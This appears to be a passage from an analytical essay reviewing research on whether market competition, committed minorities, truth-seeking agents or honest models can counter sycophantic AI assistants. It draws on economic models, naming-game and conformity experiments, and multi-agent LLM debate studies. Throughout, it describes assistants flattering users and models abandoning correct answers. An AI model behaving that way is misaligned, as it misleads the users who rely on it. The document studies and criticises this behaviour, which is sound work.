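Providers have less reason to flatter users when they also have opposing interests. Suppose a doctor leans towards drug A, and every company gains a bonus if the doctor sticks to it. Company B still does better by revealing that drug B is best, unless the bonus exceeds 9 points. But when a user asks about a family quarrel, no provider has anything to sell that would outweigh the user's goodwill. Competition is therefore least able to remove flattery on personal questions, where users are also least likely to discover their mistakes.

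On such questions, competition alone isn't enough to reveal the truth. The market also needs at least one provider that places little value on approval, perhaps because it earns its money elsewhere. If that provider's bonus is below 3 points, it gains by telling the user the truth even though its rivals don't.

Competition could also produce flattery even if the theory applies perfectly. Collina and colleagues guarantee users a high payoff by the users' own standards. In their formal model, payoffs depend only on what users do and what the facts are, so users get no pleasure from hearing that they are right. If real users do enjoy agreement, an assistant perfectly aligned with their preferences would sometimes tell them what they want to hear instead of the truth, as newspapers do in the news-market models. Competition would then push providers towards flattery.

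### Choosing by results or by feel

All these results assume that users understand how each assistant behaves. In the version where users choose one assistant, they know how good their decisions would be with each, averaged over all the questions they might ask. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume users make the best possible use of the models and draw the right conclusions from what they learn. They also acknowledge that real providers may not find the equilibrium, because it is very hard to compute.

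A hospital could come fairly close to this by testing diagnostic models on past cases with known outcomes. But most people judge an assistant by how the conversation felt, and by that standard Naveed and Fain's participants would have rejected the most accurate version. Providers competing for such users would have an incentive to seem trustworthy, which is easier than being accurate.

An independent organisation could regularly measure how often assistants give way to users who are wrong, so that people could choose an assistant without running experiments themselves. But a provider could train its model to do well on the published test and still flatter in other situations, and existing sycophancy benchmarks already produce different rankings. The testing would also help only if users cared about the results.

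### Personalised answers

Real providers serve many people with different interests, and their assistants can adapt to each person. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to this case. It compares a market where each provider can set a separate conversation rule for every user with one where each provider must offer everyone the same rule. Each user tries out the assistants and chooses one.

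Personalisation helps users if a condition similar to market alignment holds for each user separately. A weighted combination of the providers' interests in that user's actions must roughly match the user's interests. With personalised assistants, every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned provider. With a single rule for everyone, some equilibria leave all users with almost no useful information.

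Suppose two companies both know a fact that would help Ana and Ben. The first company gains 1 point if Ana acts on the fact and 2 points if Ben doesn't learn it. The second gains 1 point if Ben acts on it and 2 points if Ana doesn't learn it. If each company must tell both users the same thing, staying silent earns it 2 points and telling the truth earns it 1, so neither user learns the fact. With personalised answers, the first company can tell Ana without telling Ben, while the second tells Ben. Both users then learn the fact, and each company gets 1 point.

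Collina and colleagues compare this to a result in economics that companies can compete more fiercely when they charge each customer a separate price, because they must win over every customer individually. Personalisation also protects existing users when a new user with very different interests joins the market. With a single rule for everyone, one new user can make a provider stop informing people it used to inform.

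Only some of the providers have to meet the condition, and the result still holds if others join the market. One honest provider is again enough, but it guarantees users only the best decision they could make with what it knows. That guarantee is weak for medical decisions if the provider is poorly informed about medicine.

The researchers tested their conditions on survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Combinations of models again fitted the groups' opinions better than single models, but the fit varied by group. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. If providers' interests showed the same pattern, competition would protect some groups less than others.

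This model leaves out a serious disadvantage of personalisation, which is that it can make sycophancy worse. An assistant can use information about a user's beliefs to work out what that user would like to hear, and stored profiles have already increased inappropriate agreement in tests. Personalisation can help competing providers win users with better information, but if users choose providers by how agreeable their answers are, it helps providers flatter each user more precisely.

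Research on advertising and political campaigns also suggests that the effect depends on the audience. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models companies and campaigners that use personal data to decide which facts to show each person. Both they and their audiences can benefit, since people may hear about what matters to them. In the model, requiring consent for this use of data makes people better off only if competition is weak or uneven, people are not wary of the practice, and companies can charge them different prices. The result applies only loosely to flattery, because the senders try to match people's preferences rather than simply tell them they are right.

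### Whether careful users protect the rest

Perhaps only some people have to test assistants. An old idea in economics is that a minority of careful buyers can protect everyone else, because sellers who want the careful buyers' business must offer good deals to all. Salop and Stiglitz published an early analysis in 1977, and Armstrong's *Search and Ripoff Externalities* (2015) surveys later work.

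Armstrong describes a standard model in which several shops sell the same product. Careful buyers know every price and go to the cheapest shop, while careless buyers pick a shop at random. Each shop chooses between a low price, which may attract all the careful buyers, and a high price, which earns more from the careless ones, so shops vary their prices unpredictably. The table gives the average price paid with two shops as a percentage of the monopoly price, calculated from the model's equations. It assumes that the product costs nothing to make and that every buyer values it equally.

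| Share of careful buyers | Price paid by careless buyers | Price paid by careful buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 87% |
| 20% | 81% | 76% |
| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 80% | 27% | 18% |

Buyers who compare prices protect those who don't, but only a little when they are a small minority. When one buyer in ten compares prices, the others save about a tenth of the monopoly price. Adding shops hurts the buyers who don't compare, because each shop is less likely to win the ones who do and so concentrates on the rest.

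Armstrong describes a similar effect with advice, in an extension where a salesman steers trusting buyers towards whichever supplier pays the highest commission. Buyers who ignore him and compare prices themselves make the market better for everyone, including those who believe him.

The number of careful buyers can also change. Comparing takes effort, so people are tempted to leave it to others, and too few end up doing it. A rule meant to protect careless buyers can therefore backfire. In one of Armstrong's examples, about 95% of buyers compare prices, and the average buyer spends about 10% of the product's value, including the effort of comparing. If a law caps the price at 25% of that value, comparing is no longer worth the effort, so everybody stops and both shops charge the full 25%. A minimum standard for honesty in AI could have a similar effect if it persuaded users that all assistants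 were about equally good, although a strict enough standard would still leave people better off.

All this protection depends on shops charging careful and careless buyers the same prices, but AI assistants can treat users differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree inappropriately much more often with users who seem closed to disagreement. This difference can arise without anyone planning it. Careful users who welcome correction will tend to see an assistant at its most honest, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how it treats others. Their business also gives the provider little reason to make the assistant more honest with everyone else.

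The market then resembles another case in Armstrong's survey, in which careful and careless buyers do not affect each other. Companies sell each group what it thinks it wants. For example, sensible people don't buy lucky charms for the lottery, but that doesn't protect the gullible people who do.

The separation is unlikely to be complete. A provider usually serves all its users with the same underlying model, so training it to resist false claims from demanding customers may also make it more honest with everyone else. Testers can pose as confident users who don't want to hear objections, and publish the results. Careful users protect others most when they check the answers that less careful people would get.

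### How many people compare assistants

Counting people who use several assistants would overstate how many put this kind of pressure on providers. Someone who writes code with one and plans meals with another never sees them disagree. Even asking both the same question has little effect on the providers unless the user then gives more business to the one with the better answer.

The closest evidence in the experiments described so far is that Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for a different chatbot about a third of the time. But they lost nothing by switching, whereas people in everyday life may have to give up a familiar product that remembers past conversations. Participants may also have switched for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

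People may also compare advisers too late, as Allan Brooks did when he took his mathematical claims to Gemini only after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT.

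## What research on committed minorities does and does not show

An honest system may not have to reach everyone itself, because a few people it convinces might win over everyone else if they hold firm. Research on committed minorities, groups whose members never change their position, seems to support this hope. The popular claim that 10% or 25% of a population can change the rest comes from this research. Researchers use the term "critical mass" for the smallest committed minority that succeeds.

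Most of these studies are about conventions, such as what to call something, and conventions differ from facts in ways that matter here.

### The naming game

The best-known estimate comes from the naming game, a simple model of how a population settles on a word. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, studied a version with two names, A and B. Everyone keeps a list containing one name or both, and each round has three steps:

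1. Two people meet at random, one as speaker and the other as listener.
2. The speaker says a name from their own list, choosing at random if it contains both.
3. If the listener's list already contains that name, both people delete the other one. If it doesn't, the listener adds the name.

Suppose everyone in an office calls the weekly meeting "the huddle", except for one woman who insists on "the stand-up". Tom hears "stand-up" from her and starts using both names. If the next colleague he listens to says "huddle", he goes back to using only that. If he hears "stand-up" again first, he drops "huddle" and spreads "stand-up" instead. He will rarely hear "stand-up" twice in a row if only one colleague insists on it, but he might if several do.

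Xie and colleagues started everyone on B except a committed minority that always said A. If anyone can meet anyone, the critical mass is 9.8% of the population. Above that threshold, A takes over quickly, even in very large populations. Below it, the time needed grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population the change practically never happens. With 5% committed, their equations settle with about 89% of the population still knowing only B. That share is still 65% just below the threshold, and it falls to zero just above it.

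### An experiment with people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, each participant met a random member of their group, and both typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. They saw only the choices made in their own pair and did not know how large the group was.

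Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who had agreed in advance to use a different name every time. In five groups, these people made up less than 25% of the group, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up between 25% and 31%, and at least 72% of the others ended up using the new name. In one case, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

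The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the critical mass for these groups probably lay in between. The study had only ten groups, and Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal figure.

They explain the sudden change with a model in which people choose whichever name would have paid best over about their last 12 rounds. Suppose someone switches once more than half of their last 12 partners have used the new name. If 15% of the group uses it, the chance of this is about 1 in 1,500. If 25% uses it, the chance is about 20 times as high. Each person who switches then uses the new name with others, which makes those partners more likely to switch too.

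### Why estimates run from 0.3% to 40%

Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, collected estimates from very different settings. Studies of women in corporate leadership suggested that norms change once women hold 30% of positions, or perhaps nearly 40%. An analysis of changes in English and Spanish usage found that committed minorities as small as 0.3% could prevail. The leadership figures are hypotheses based on observation, and nobody tested them by varying the size of the minority.

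Model results also depend on assumptions about people, and an important one is how much they remember. In the model studied in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (Wyse and Foxall, 2024), people hold whichever opinion they have heard most often in their last few conversations. If they remember only one conversation, any committed minority eventually wins, because ordinary people convert one another equally often in both directions and only the committed members shift the balance. With 1% committed, half of the others would hold the new opinion after listening about 69 times each, although individuals would still be switching back and forth. Longer memories make people harder to convert, though in Centola and colleagues' model the critical mass stays well below 50% even when people remember more than 100 rounds.

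The result also depends on how readily people settle on one name. In the standard naming game, a listener who recognises a name always deletes the other. Iacopini and colleagues varied how often this happens, so that people could keep both names. They ran the game on recorded face-to-face contacts among 327 people at a French high school, with one committed person (0.3% of the population). When recognising a name led people to delete the other about a third of the time, the committed person converted everybody in 95% of the runs. When it always did, the same person failed to spread the new name. People who are slow to drop the old name are also slow to drop the new one, so Tom would still remember "stand-up" after hearing "huddle" from someone else. When people were even more reluctant to drop a name, both names survived, even with 3% of the population committed.

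How much the committed members talk also matters. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) found that a committed group of highly active members could be about a tenth the size of a randomly chosen one and have the same effect. Partisan divisions made the existing consensus harder to overturn.

A claim that "25% is enough" therefore has no general meaning. Nobody has measured how much people remember of what AI systems tell them, or how readily they give up a belief, so we can't use these models to estimate what share of AI systems would need to be honest.

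### The same test with language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, also ran the naming game with AI agents, using groups of 24 or 48 copies of the same model. Pairs of agents chose between two letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent could see its own last few rounds. Once a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always chose the other one.

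The critical mass ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with the older Llama 2, where the committed agents were the majority. It also depended on which letter the group had already agreed on. Groups tended to drift towards one of the two letters, even when agents showed no preference on their first move, and a consensus on that letter was harder to overturn. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

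In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this imbalance for many pairs of words, using a mathematical model of large populations of agents. With a small DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% was enough to replace one label for an emotion with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. For another pair of labels, the thresholds were closer, at 21% in one direction and 29% in the other. Some changes were impossible for a committed group of any size.

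Critical mass in these populations therefore depends on both the model and the options. An honest minority's task would be easy if the group already tended towards the true answer and very hard if it tended towards a false one. The experiments don't show which is more common, because their options were letters or labels, which are neither true nor false.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of who talks to whom. The researchers simulated 10,000 agents whose behaviour they had copied from four language models, including GPT-4o. In some networks a few agents, known as hubs, had many more connections than the rest. The table gives the median critical mass for each placement of the committed agents.

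| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with few connections | 35% | 15% |

Committed agents were never less effective as hubs than in other positions. Populations were usually easier to tip when agents were connected in a network than when every agent could meet every other, but there were exceptions. With Llama 3.1 in the sparsest network, a randomly placed minority had to make up a median of 31% of the population to overturn the letter or word that agents preferred, compared with 24% when all agents could meet.

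If something similar holds for people and their assistants, making one very popular assistant honest would do more good than launching ten honest ones that hardly anyone uses. The popular assistant's mistakes would also do more harm.

### One dissenter in a small group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. But when everyone else in the room, all working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, participants made only a quarter as many errors.

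Participants' errors still fell to 9% when the one person who disagreed with the group chose a line that was even further off. Breaking the group's unanimity was enough to make many people trust their own judgment, even when the dissenter was wrong.

This is encouraging for someone who privately doubts what several flattering assistants have said, since one dissenting answer might be enough to make them act on that doubt. But Asch's participants could see the right answer, and most who conformed did so because the others were watching or because they began to distrust their own judgement. A user convinced by flattery has no right answer to go back to, and an assistant doesn't embarrass anyone in front of a group.

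In 1969, Serge Moscovici and his colleagues tested whether a minority could sway a majority. They showed groups of six people a series of blue slides, and two members of each group, who were working for the researchers, called every slide green. The other four called slides green in 8.4% of their answers, compared with 0.25% in groups without such a minority. When the two called only two thirds of the slides green, the figure dropped to 1.25%.

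Consistency clearly helped, but its effect was small. In Moscovici's experiment, a minority that made up a third of the group and never wavered changed about one in twelve of the majority's answers. That minority was wrong, so its influence did not come from better evidence. Minorities also rarely prevail in juries, where the side with a majority on the first ballot wins about 90% of the time.

### Why the thresholds do not carry over to honest AI

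The clearest difference is between conventions and facts. Ye and Zino point out in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) that a convention is valuable mostly because other people follow it. Spanish speakers have written the word for "only" as both *solo* and *sólo*, and either spelling works about as well as long as readers expect it. But someone who knows a fact, such as the right tax deadline, can avoid a fine even if everyone around them believes in a later one.

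In Centola and colleagues' experiment, each convert gave the next person a financial reason to switch. A fact doesn't become more useful to believe when more people believe it, so there is no reason to expect a sudden change at 25%. However, people can check a fact, which they can't do with a new name. A programmer can run code once and show a whole team that it crashes. The naming game leaves out this advantage, unlike models in which the truth attracts people's beliefs.

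Some beliefs about facts work partly like conventions. A parent whose friends all distrust a vaccine may lose those friends by praising it, regardless of the evidence. The research on committed minorities is more relevant in such cases, because the parent's decision about whether to praise the vaccine depends on how many others would agree.

Sycophantic systems also differ from the majority in these studies, whose members all use the same name and draw waverers back to it. Sycophantic assistants repeat each user's belief back instead of defending a position of their own, so they tell one user that the vaccine is safe and another that it is dangerous. An honest minority therefore has to overcome each user's existing belief rather than a rival consensus.

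We can roughly estimate the effect of this using Wyse and Foxall's rule that people believe whatever they have heard most often recently. Suppose someone holds a false belief, and a tenth of the answers they read come from an honest system that is always right, while the rest repeat what they currently believe.

| Number of recent answers the person goes by | Average number of answers before they accept the truth |
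|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 5 | about 240 |
| 11 | more than 7,000 |

Once users accept the truth, the flattering systems repeat it back to them, so they never return to the false belief. In principle, any honest share above zero is therefore enough to correct users eventually, but someone with a long memory may never be corrected in practice. The naive users in Chandra and colleagues' model count every answer they have received, which is why a minority of honest answers could not correct those already convinced. Flattery is easier to overcome than organised opposition only for people who give a lot of weight to the latest thing they read.

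Conversations with assistants are also mostly private. In the naming game, a convert immediately begins to convert others, and without this a small minority could not tip a large population. An assistant that corrects one user has no contact with the people that user knows, and the correction doesn't reach the user's other assistants unless the user mentions it. The correction spreads only if people talk to each other about it. Otherwise, an honest system helps only its own users, and there is no critical mass that would tip the rest of the population.

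None of these thresholds, including the naming game's, depends on whether the committed minority is right. If 10% of AI systems could convince the rest of the truth through persistence alone, the same share could also convince them of a falsehood. Centola and colleagues mention research on a Chinese government programme that pays people to steer discussions on social media, and Flint and colleagues treat committed agents as potential attackers.

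Liars may find it easier than honest systems to act as a committed minority. A committed minority never changes its position, but an honest system has to change its answer when the evidence changes and admit uncertainty when the evidence is weak. Two honest systems with different information may also disagree. Moscovici's results suggest that such behavior would reduce their influence, while a propaganda tool can repeat the same claim with full confidence every time. The problem is smaller for well-established facts, because honest systems should keep giving the same answer.

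### Whether one correct model wins a factual discussion

A closer test of honest AI is to let several models discuss a question that has a right answer. Developers already use such discussions, usually called multi-agent debate, hoping that models will correct each other's mistakes. Each model typically answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then answers again.

*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examined debates between two or three models that disagreed at the start, with at least one giving the right answer. Pairs, in which one model began right and the other wrong, failed to agree on the right answer after five rounds in 55% to 63% of cases on difficult exam questions and 80% to 86% on common-sense questions. Some of these pairs still disagreed at the end, so the correct model had not always given in. Groups of three failed in only 27%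 to 52% of cases, but some began with two correct models.

Models that abandoned correct answers also tended to copy others without reasoning of their own, as judged by another AI model. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of agreeableness by instructing each model to be more or less willing to disagree. Accuracy was usually lowest when all the models were very agreeable. The best groups were less agreeable overall, though some combined an independent model with a more cooperative one. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations was only 5.9 percentage points, which suggests that independent models can improve a discussion, but only modestly.

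The capability of the listening models seems to matter more. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave groups of models logic puzzles about people who always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. When they were in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6%. Models that began in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time.

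These percentages measure how often members of a wrong majority corrected themselves, not how often a lone correct model persuaded the group. Still, they suggest that a good argument doesn't help models that can't follow it. But discussion could help much more on the easiest puzzles, where the share that groups solved completely rose from 17% before the debate to 69% after it. Models fairly rarely gave up a wrong majority view, but those changes were the most strongly linked to a correct final answer.

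Asking models to care about accuracy may not stop them from abandoning right answers. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) told the models they would score points for correct answers and should try to maximise their score. The models switched from right answers to wrong ones about as often as before.

The most careful comparison is by Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave one, two or all three models in a group a short false passage about the question, chosen because it was especially misleading. They compared each debate with a vote among three models that had read the same material but could not discuss it. This separates the effect of discussion from the effect of two models outvoting one.

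When one model in three had read the false passage, discussion never did significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it did worse, by 7 to 12 percentage points, because the misinformed model sometimes persuaded the others, who would otherwise have outvoted it. When two or three models had read the passage, so that most of the group was misinformed, discussion did better than the vote by up to 24 points, though the gains were much less consistent for one of the three models tested.

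Becker and colleagues also gave some models a true passage, and the truth had an advantage. On common-sense questions, giving one model the true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving one model a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the damage from misleading all three. The gap was smaller on questions that required several facts, and one model showed no gap. This imbalance, which the naming game lacks, gives some reason for hope about a well-informed minority.

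But the other two models in these groups had read nothing misleading and had not been told to flatter, so the informed model did not have to overcome a false belief that others kept confirming. None of the experiments placed one honest model among many sycophantic ones. The informed model also made up a third of its group, a much larger share than one honest system in ten. Most of the models were small or are now outdated, so today's leading assistants might follow a correct argument more reliably.

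Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning the models that the extra information might be unreliable. This recovered up to 18 points of lost accuracy when the group voted on its answer. The warning did not require a correct model in the group, and it did no significant harm when the information was true.

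## How far a few truth seekers can lead a population

In the naming game, a false answer can win as easily as a true one, because nothing in the model favours the truth. Other models of opinion favour the truth by including some people who check the facts, at least now and then. What they learn can spread to people who never check.

### A model in which the truth attracts people

Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, asked how well a group finds the truth if only some of its members look for it. Each opinion in their model is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a charity's income that reaches the people it helps. In each round, everyone averages the opinions that lie within a fixed distance of their own, including their own, and ignores the rest. Most people simply adopt that average. Truth seekers mix it with the true value:

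new opinion = *α* × truth + (1 − *α*) × average of nearby opinions.

Here *α* is how strongly the truth pulls on that person, and it is zero for anyone who does not seek the truth. The fixed distance measures how open people are to disagreement.

Suppose the charity passes on 90% of its income. Nina thinks it passes on 50%, Paul thinks 40%, and both listen to opinions within 20 points of their own. Nina sometimes looks at the charity's accounts, which gives her an *α* of 0.4. Their opinions average 45%, so Paul moves to 45% and Nina to 63%. They are now 18 points apart, so they still listen to each other. In the next round Paul moves to 54% and Nina to about 68%. Both eventually reach 90%, though Paul never looks at the accounts.

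Hegselmann and Krause proved that, under fairly weak conditions, this process leads everyone to the truth if everyone feels some pull towards it, however slight. They called this the funnel theorem. Their "leading the pack" theorem, that a single truth seeker can lead everyone else to the truth under certain conditions, is more relevant to a small share of honest AI systems.

As long as everyone stays within range of everyone else, the share of truth seekers affects only how fast the group approaches the truth. The formula implies that the group's average distance from the truth shrinks each round by a fraction equal to *α* times that share. With an *α* of 0.5, the distance halves about every 14 rounds if 10% of people are truth seekers, and about every 140 rounds if 1% are. There is no critical mass, so even 1% is enough given enough rounds.

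### How people get left behind

The guarantee is weaker when people can lose contact with one another. Hegselmann and Krause conjectured from simulations that truth seekers always reach the truth, even among people who don't seek it. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (Kurz and Rambau, 2011) proved this, but also showed that the other people may never get there. A person won't be drawn to the truth if no chain of nearby opinions connects them to a truth seeker.

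Even the truth seekers' progress can be slow and uneven. One who has almost reached the truth may come within range of someone on the far side of it and move away again for a while. Kurz and Rambau showed that the group's size, its openness and the strength of the truth's pull are not enough to limit how long approaching the truth can take.

A stronger truth seeker can be a worse leader. If Nina studies the accounts more closely and her *α* is 0.5, she moves to 67.5% in the first round while Paul moves to 45%. They are now 22.5 points apart, so Paul stops listening to her and stays at 45% permanently. *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking* (Su and Yu, 2017) notes that adding truth seekers or strengthening the truth's pull can prevent a group from finding the truth when it otherwise would have.

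Flattery can break contact in the same way. In the case where Nina's *α* is 0.4, suppose Paul also asks two assistants, and both repeat his own 40% back to him. If he counts them as two more opinions, he averages one 50% and three 40%s and moves only to 42.5%. This slows him enough that Nina, at 63%, is just out of range, and he ignores her from then on.

An honest assistant would have a harder time than Nina. It would tell Paul straight away that the figure is 90%, and in this model he would ignore it because that is 50 points from his estimate. It couldn't honestly offer him 60% first to keep him listening. It could still reach him indirectly, by informing people whose views are closer to his.

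Real people have no such sharp cut-off. Allan Brooks gave up his mathematical theory after Gemini told him flatly that it was impossible, an answer about as far from his own view as possible. The cut-off is best read as a simple way to represent people who dismiss sources that disagree with them too much.

Random changes in opinion can restore lost contact. Su and Yu added a small random change to every opinion in every round, to represent news, broadcasts and rumours. They proved that a single truth seeker then eventually brings everyone close to the truth, because the random changes move stragglers back into range. The guarantee is weak when truth seekers are rare. For one truth seeker in 100, with an *α* of 0.5 and a range of 20 points, their formulas allow random changes of at most 0.07 points a round. With changes of that size, they guarantee only that everyone ends up within about 13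 points of the truth. The proof also relies on an extremely unlikely sequence of random changes eventually occurring, so it gives no useful estimate of how long this would take.

Liu and Mo (2018) extended the result to people who differ in how open they are, and proved that large random changes can drive some of them away from the truth. Flattering answers lean towards what the user already thinks, so they are not random in this sense.

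The basic patterns also appear when people meet in pairs instead of all averaging at once. Malarz's *Truth seekers in opinion dynamics models* simulated 500 people this way and found qualitatively similar results, including in a run with only 2% truth seekers. The assumption that everyone is equally open to other opinions matters more. Researchers had long suspected that opinions always settle even when openness varies, but *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, 2026) gives a counterexample. In its group of six people with different ranges of openness and no truth seekers, four people's opinions repeat the same ten-round cycle forever. Proofs that assume equal openness may therefore fail for real populations, where some people listen widely and others hardly at all.

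### When someone pushes a falsehood

*Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model* (Douven and Hegselmann, 2021) adds two kinds of people to the model. Campaigners hold a false opinion and never change it, like a committed minority. Free riders listen to others but never check the facts. Kurz and Rambau's guarantee for truth seekers no longer applies, because it requires everyone to give some weight to nearby opinions, and campaigners give them none.

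The most damaging falsehoods were close to the truth. In one set of simulations, the true value was 0.1, and 50 truth seekers listened to opinions within 0.2 of their own. When 25 campaigners promoted 0.3, the truth seekers' total squared error over 50 rounds was about 36% higher than without campaigners. When the campaigners promoted 0.5 or 0.7, there was no significant increase. The truth seekers soon moved out of range of those values, but 0.3 stayed within range even after they had come close to the truth.

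Free riders extended the campaigners' reach. In one run, campaigners at 0.7 were too far away to influence truth seekers near 0.1 directly, but free riders in between listened to both groups. The campaigners held the free riders back, and the free riders kept the truth seekers slightly off the truth. In another set of runs, each with 90 people, truth seekers reached the truth even when campaigners vastly outnumbered them, provided there were few free riders. With many free riders, a handful of campaigners was enough to keep the truth seekers from reaching it.

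Most people are free riders on most questions, since nobody has time to check everything. Sycophantic assistants have no position of their own, so they aren't campaigners. But a user whose assistant confirms every belief could become a campaigner by growing too sure of a false belief to listen to friends who doubt it.

Glass and Glass (2021), in *Opinion dynamics of social learning with a conflicting source*, studied a rival source that could represent a radical group, an opinion leader or a media outlet. In some cases everyone still reached the truth, but in a wide range of others the population split between truth seekers and everyone else. Glass and Glass also compared two ways for the truth to reach people when there was no rival source. Increasing the proportion of truth seekers made little difference when access to the truth was more restricted.

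### A little evidence that everyone trusts

People also have to decide whom to believe, and many believe whoever agrees with them. Perfors and Navarro (2019), in *Why do echo chambers form?*, simulated groups of 6 or 18 people who used Bayes' rule to work out both what was true and who was trustworthy. Although everyone reported their beliefs honestly, groups whose members started with very different views were likely to split into camps that trusted only their own members.

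Perfors and Navarro then added a source of information that everyone trusted completely. When this source supplied 2% of the information, a substantial proportion of the groups ended up with shared beliefs and high trust. At 4%, the camps consistently disappeared. The source moved people's beliefs a little, which led them to trust others who agreed with it and to learn from those people too.

This 4% is probably the most encouraging figure for a small honest share, because it is a share of the information received, not of people or models. But the result depends heavily on trust, since everyone had access to the source and nobody had to judge whether it was reliable. Perfors and Navarro think that earlier simulations found little benefit from such evidence because the people in them did not fully share or trust it. In one, people looked only for evidence about the hypothesis they already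 favoured. In another, they often became so certain of their beliefs that they ignored the evidence.

The starting point was also favourable because people's initial beliefs were scattered around the truth. The source had to bring them together but did not have to correct a shared error. The other 96% of the information came from people with views of their own, whereas flattering assistants would have repeated each person's view back to them.

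Perfors and Navarro also had people talk less about the subject they disagreed on. Trust grew, but beliefs about that subject drifted further apart. An honest assistant that avoided contentious topics to keep its users' trust might face the same problem.

### When assistants echo and when they amplify

None of these models includes assistants that adapt to what each user believes. The calculation below is new and adds them in the simplest way. Let *x* be a person's belief, from −1 (certain of the falsehood) to +1 (certain of the truth). In each round, a share *h* of the answers they read is honest and pulls them towards +1. The other answers give the person's own belief back, multiplied by *g*. The new belief is

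*h* + (1 − *h*)*gx*,

except that it can't go below −1 or above +1.

If *g* is 1, flattering answers only echo the user. The user's distance from the truth then shrinks each round by a fraction equal to the honest share, so any honest share above zero eventually brings the user close to the truth. A user who starts out certain of the falsehood crosses the midpoint after 7 rounds with an honest share of 10%, and after 69 rounds with 1%.

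If *g* is above 1, flattering answers are more extreme than the user's own view. A user at −1 then escapes only if *h* exceeds (*g* − 1)/(*g* + 1).

| Amplification *g* | Honest share needed to free someone certain of the falsehood | What happens with an honest share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (echo) | Any above zero | Everyone reaches the truth |
| 1.1 | 4.8% | Everyone reaches the truth |
| 1.5 | 20% | People who start below −0.29 end up certain of the falsehood |
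| 2 | 33% | People who start below −0.13 end up certain of the falsehood |

Just above the threshold, recovery is slow. With a *g* of 1.1 and an honest share of 5%, a person at −1 needs 53 rounds to reach the midpoint, compared with 14 if the other answers only echo. The thresholds also depend on the scale's limits on conviction. Without those limits, rescuing everyone would take honest shares of about 9%, 33% and 50% for the three levels of amplification in the table.

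In this calculation, honest answers tip undecided people slightly towards the truth, and flattering answers then amplify that leaning. The calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that honest answers are always right and that users give them as much weight as flattering ones. It also leaves out chance and any memory of earlier answers. In Chandra and colleagues' model, where honest answers are often misleading and old evidence keeps its weight, convinced users need a far higher honest share.

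It therefore matters whether real assistants echo or amplify. In this calculation, two people with opposite leanings move closer together when (1 − *h*)*g* is below 1 and further apart when it is above 1. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment narrowed the gap by about a fifth, which would correspond to a value of roughly 0.8. The extra-flattering version left the gap about the same, which would correspond to 1. If those values held over many rounds, even people certain of a falsehood would escape it.

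But those conversations were short and mostly about economic decisions. Long conversations about personal theories may be different. In the logs of people whom chatbots had harmed, the assistants often told users that their ideas had grand significance, which looks more like amplification.

### Teachers in a network of chatbot users

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Teacher Knows It Best*, combined sycophantic chatbots with social influence, extending their model of a single user. They describe each user's conviction in log-odds, a scale on which zero means undecided and certainty is infinitely far away. Positive numbers stand for delusion and negative ones for reality, so −4.6 means being 99% sure of the truth. Four influences change an ordinary user's conviction:

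- The user's conversations with a chatbot push it towards a resting point that may be delusional.
- Ordinary users they know pull it towards their own convictions.
- Any "teachers" they know pull it towards theirs.
- Random noise moves it in either direction.

Teachers are a small group of well-informed users at the best-connected points of the network. They ignore everyone else, and their conviction moves towards reality at a constant speed. Each neighbour pulls on a person's conviction in proportion to how far apart their convictions are. A teacher therefore influences someone more the more they disagree, whereas in Hegselmann and Krause's model, people stop listening to those they disagree with too much.

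The main simulations placed 1,000 users in a network where a few people had far more connections than the rest. Without teachers, the average user ended up on the delusional side and stayed there. When 5% of users were teachers, the average user eventually left the delusional side. Ordinary users began close to undecided and the teachers already leaned towards reality, so these runs show that teachers can overcome the steady push from chatbots, but not that they can reverse entrenched delusions across a population.

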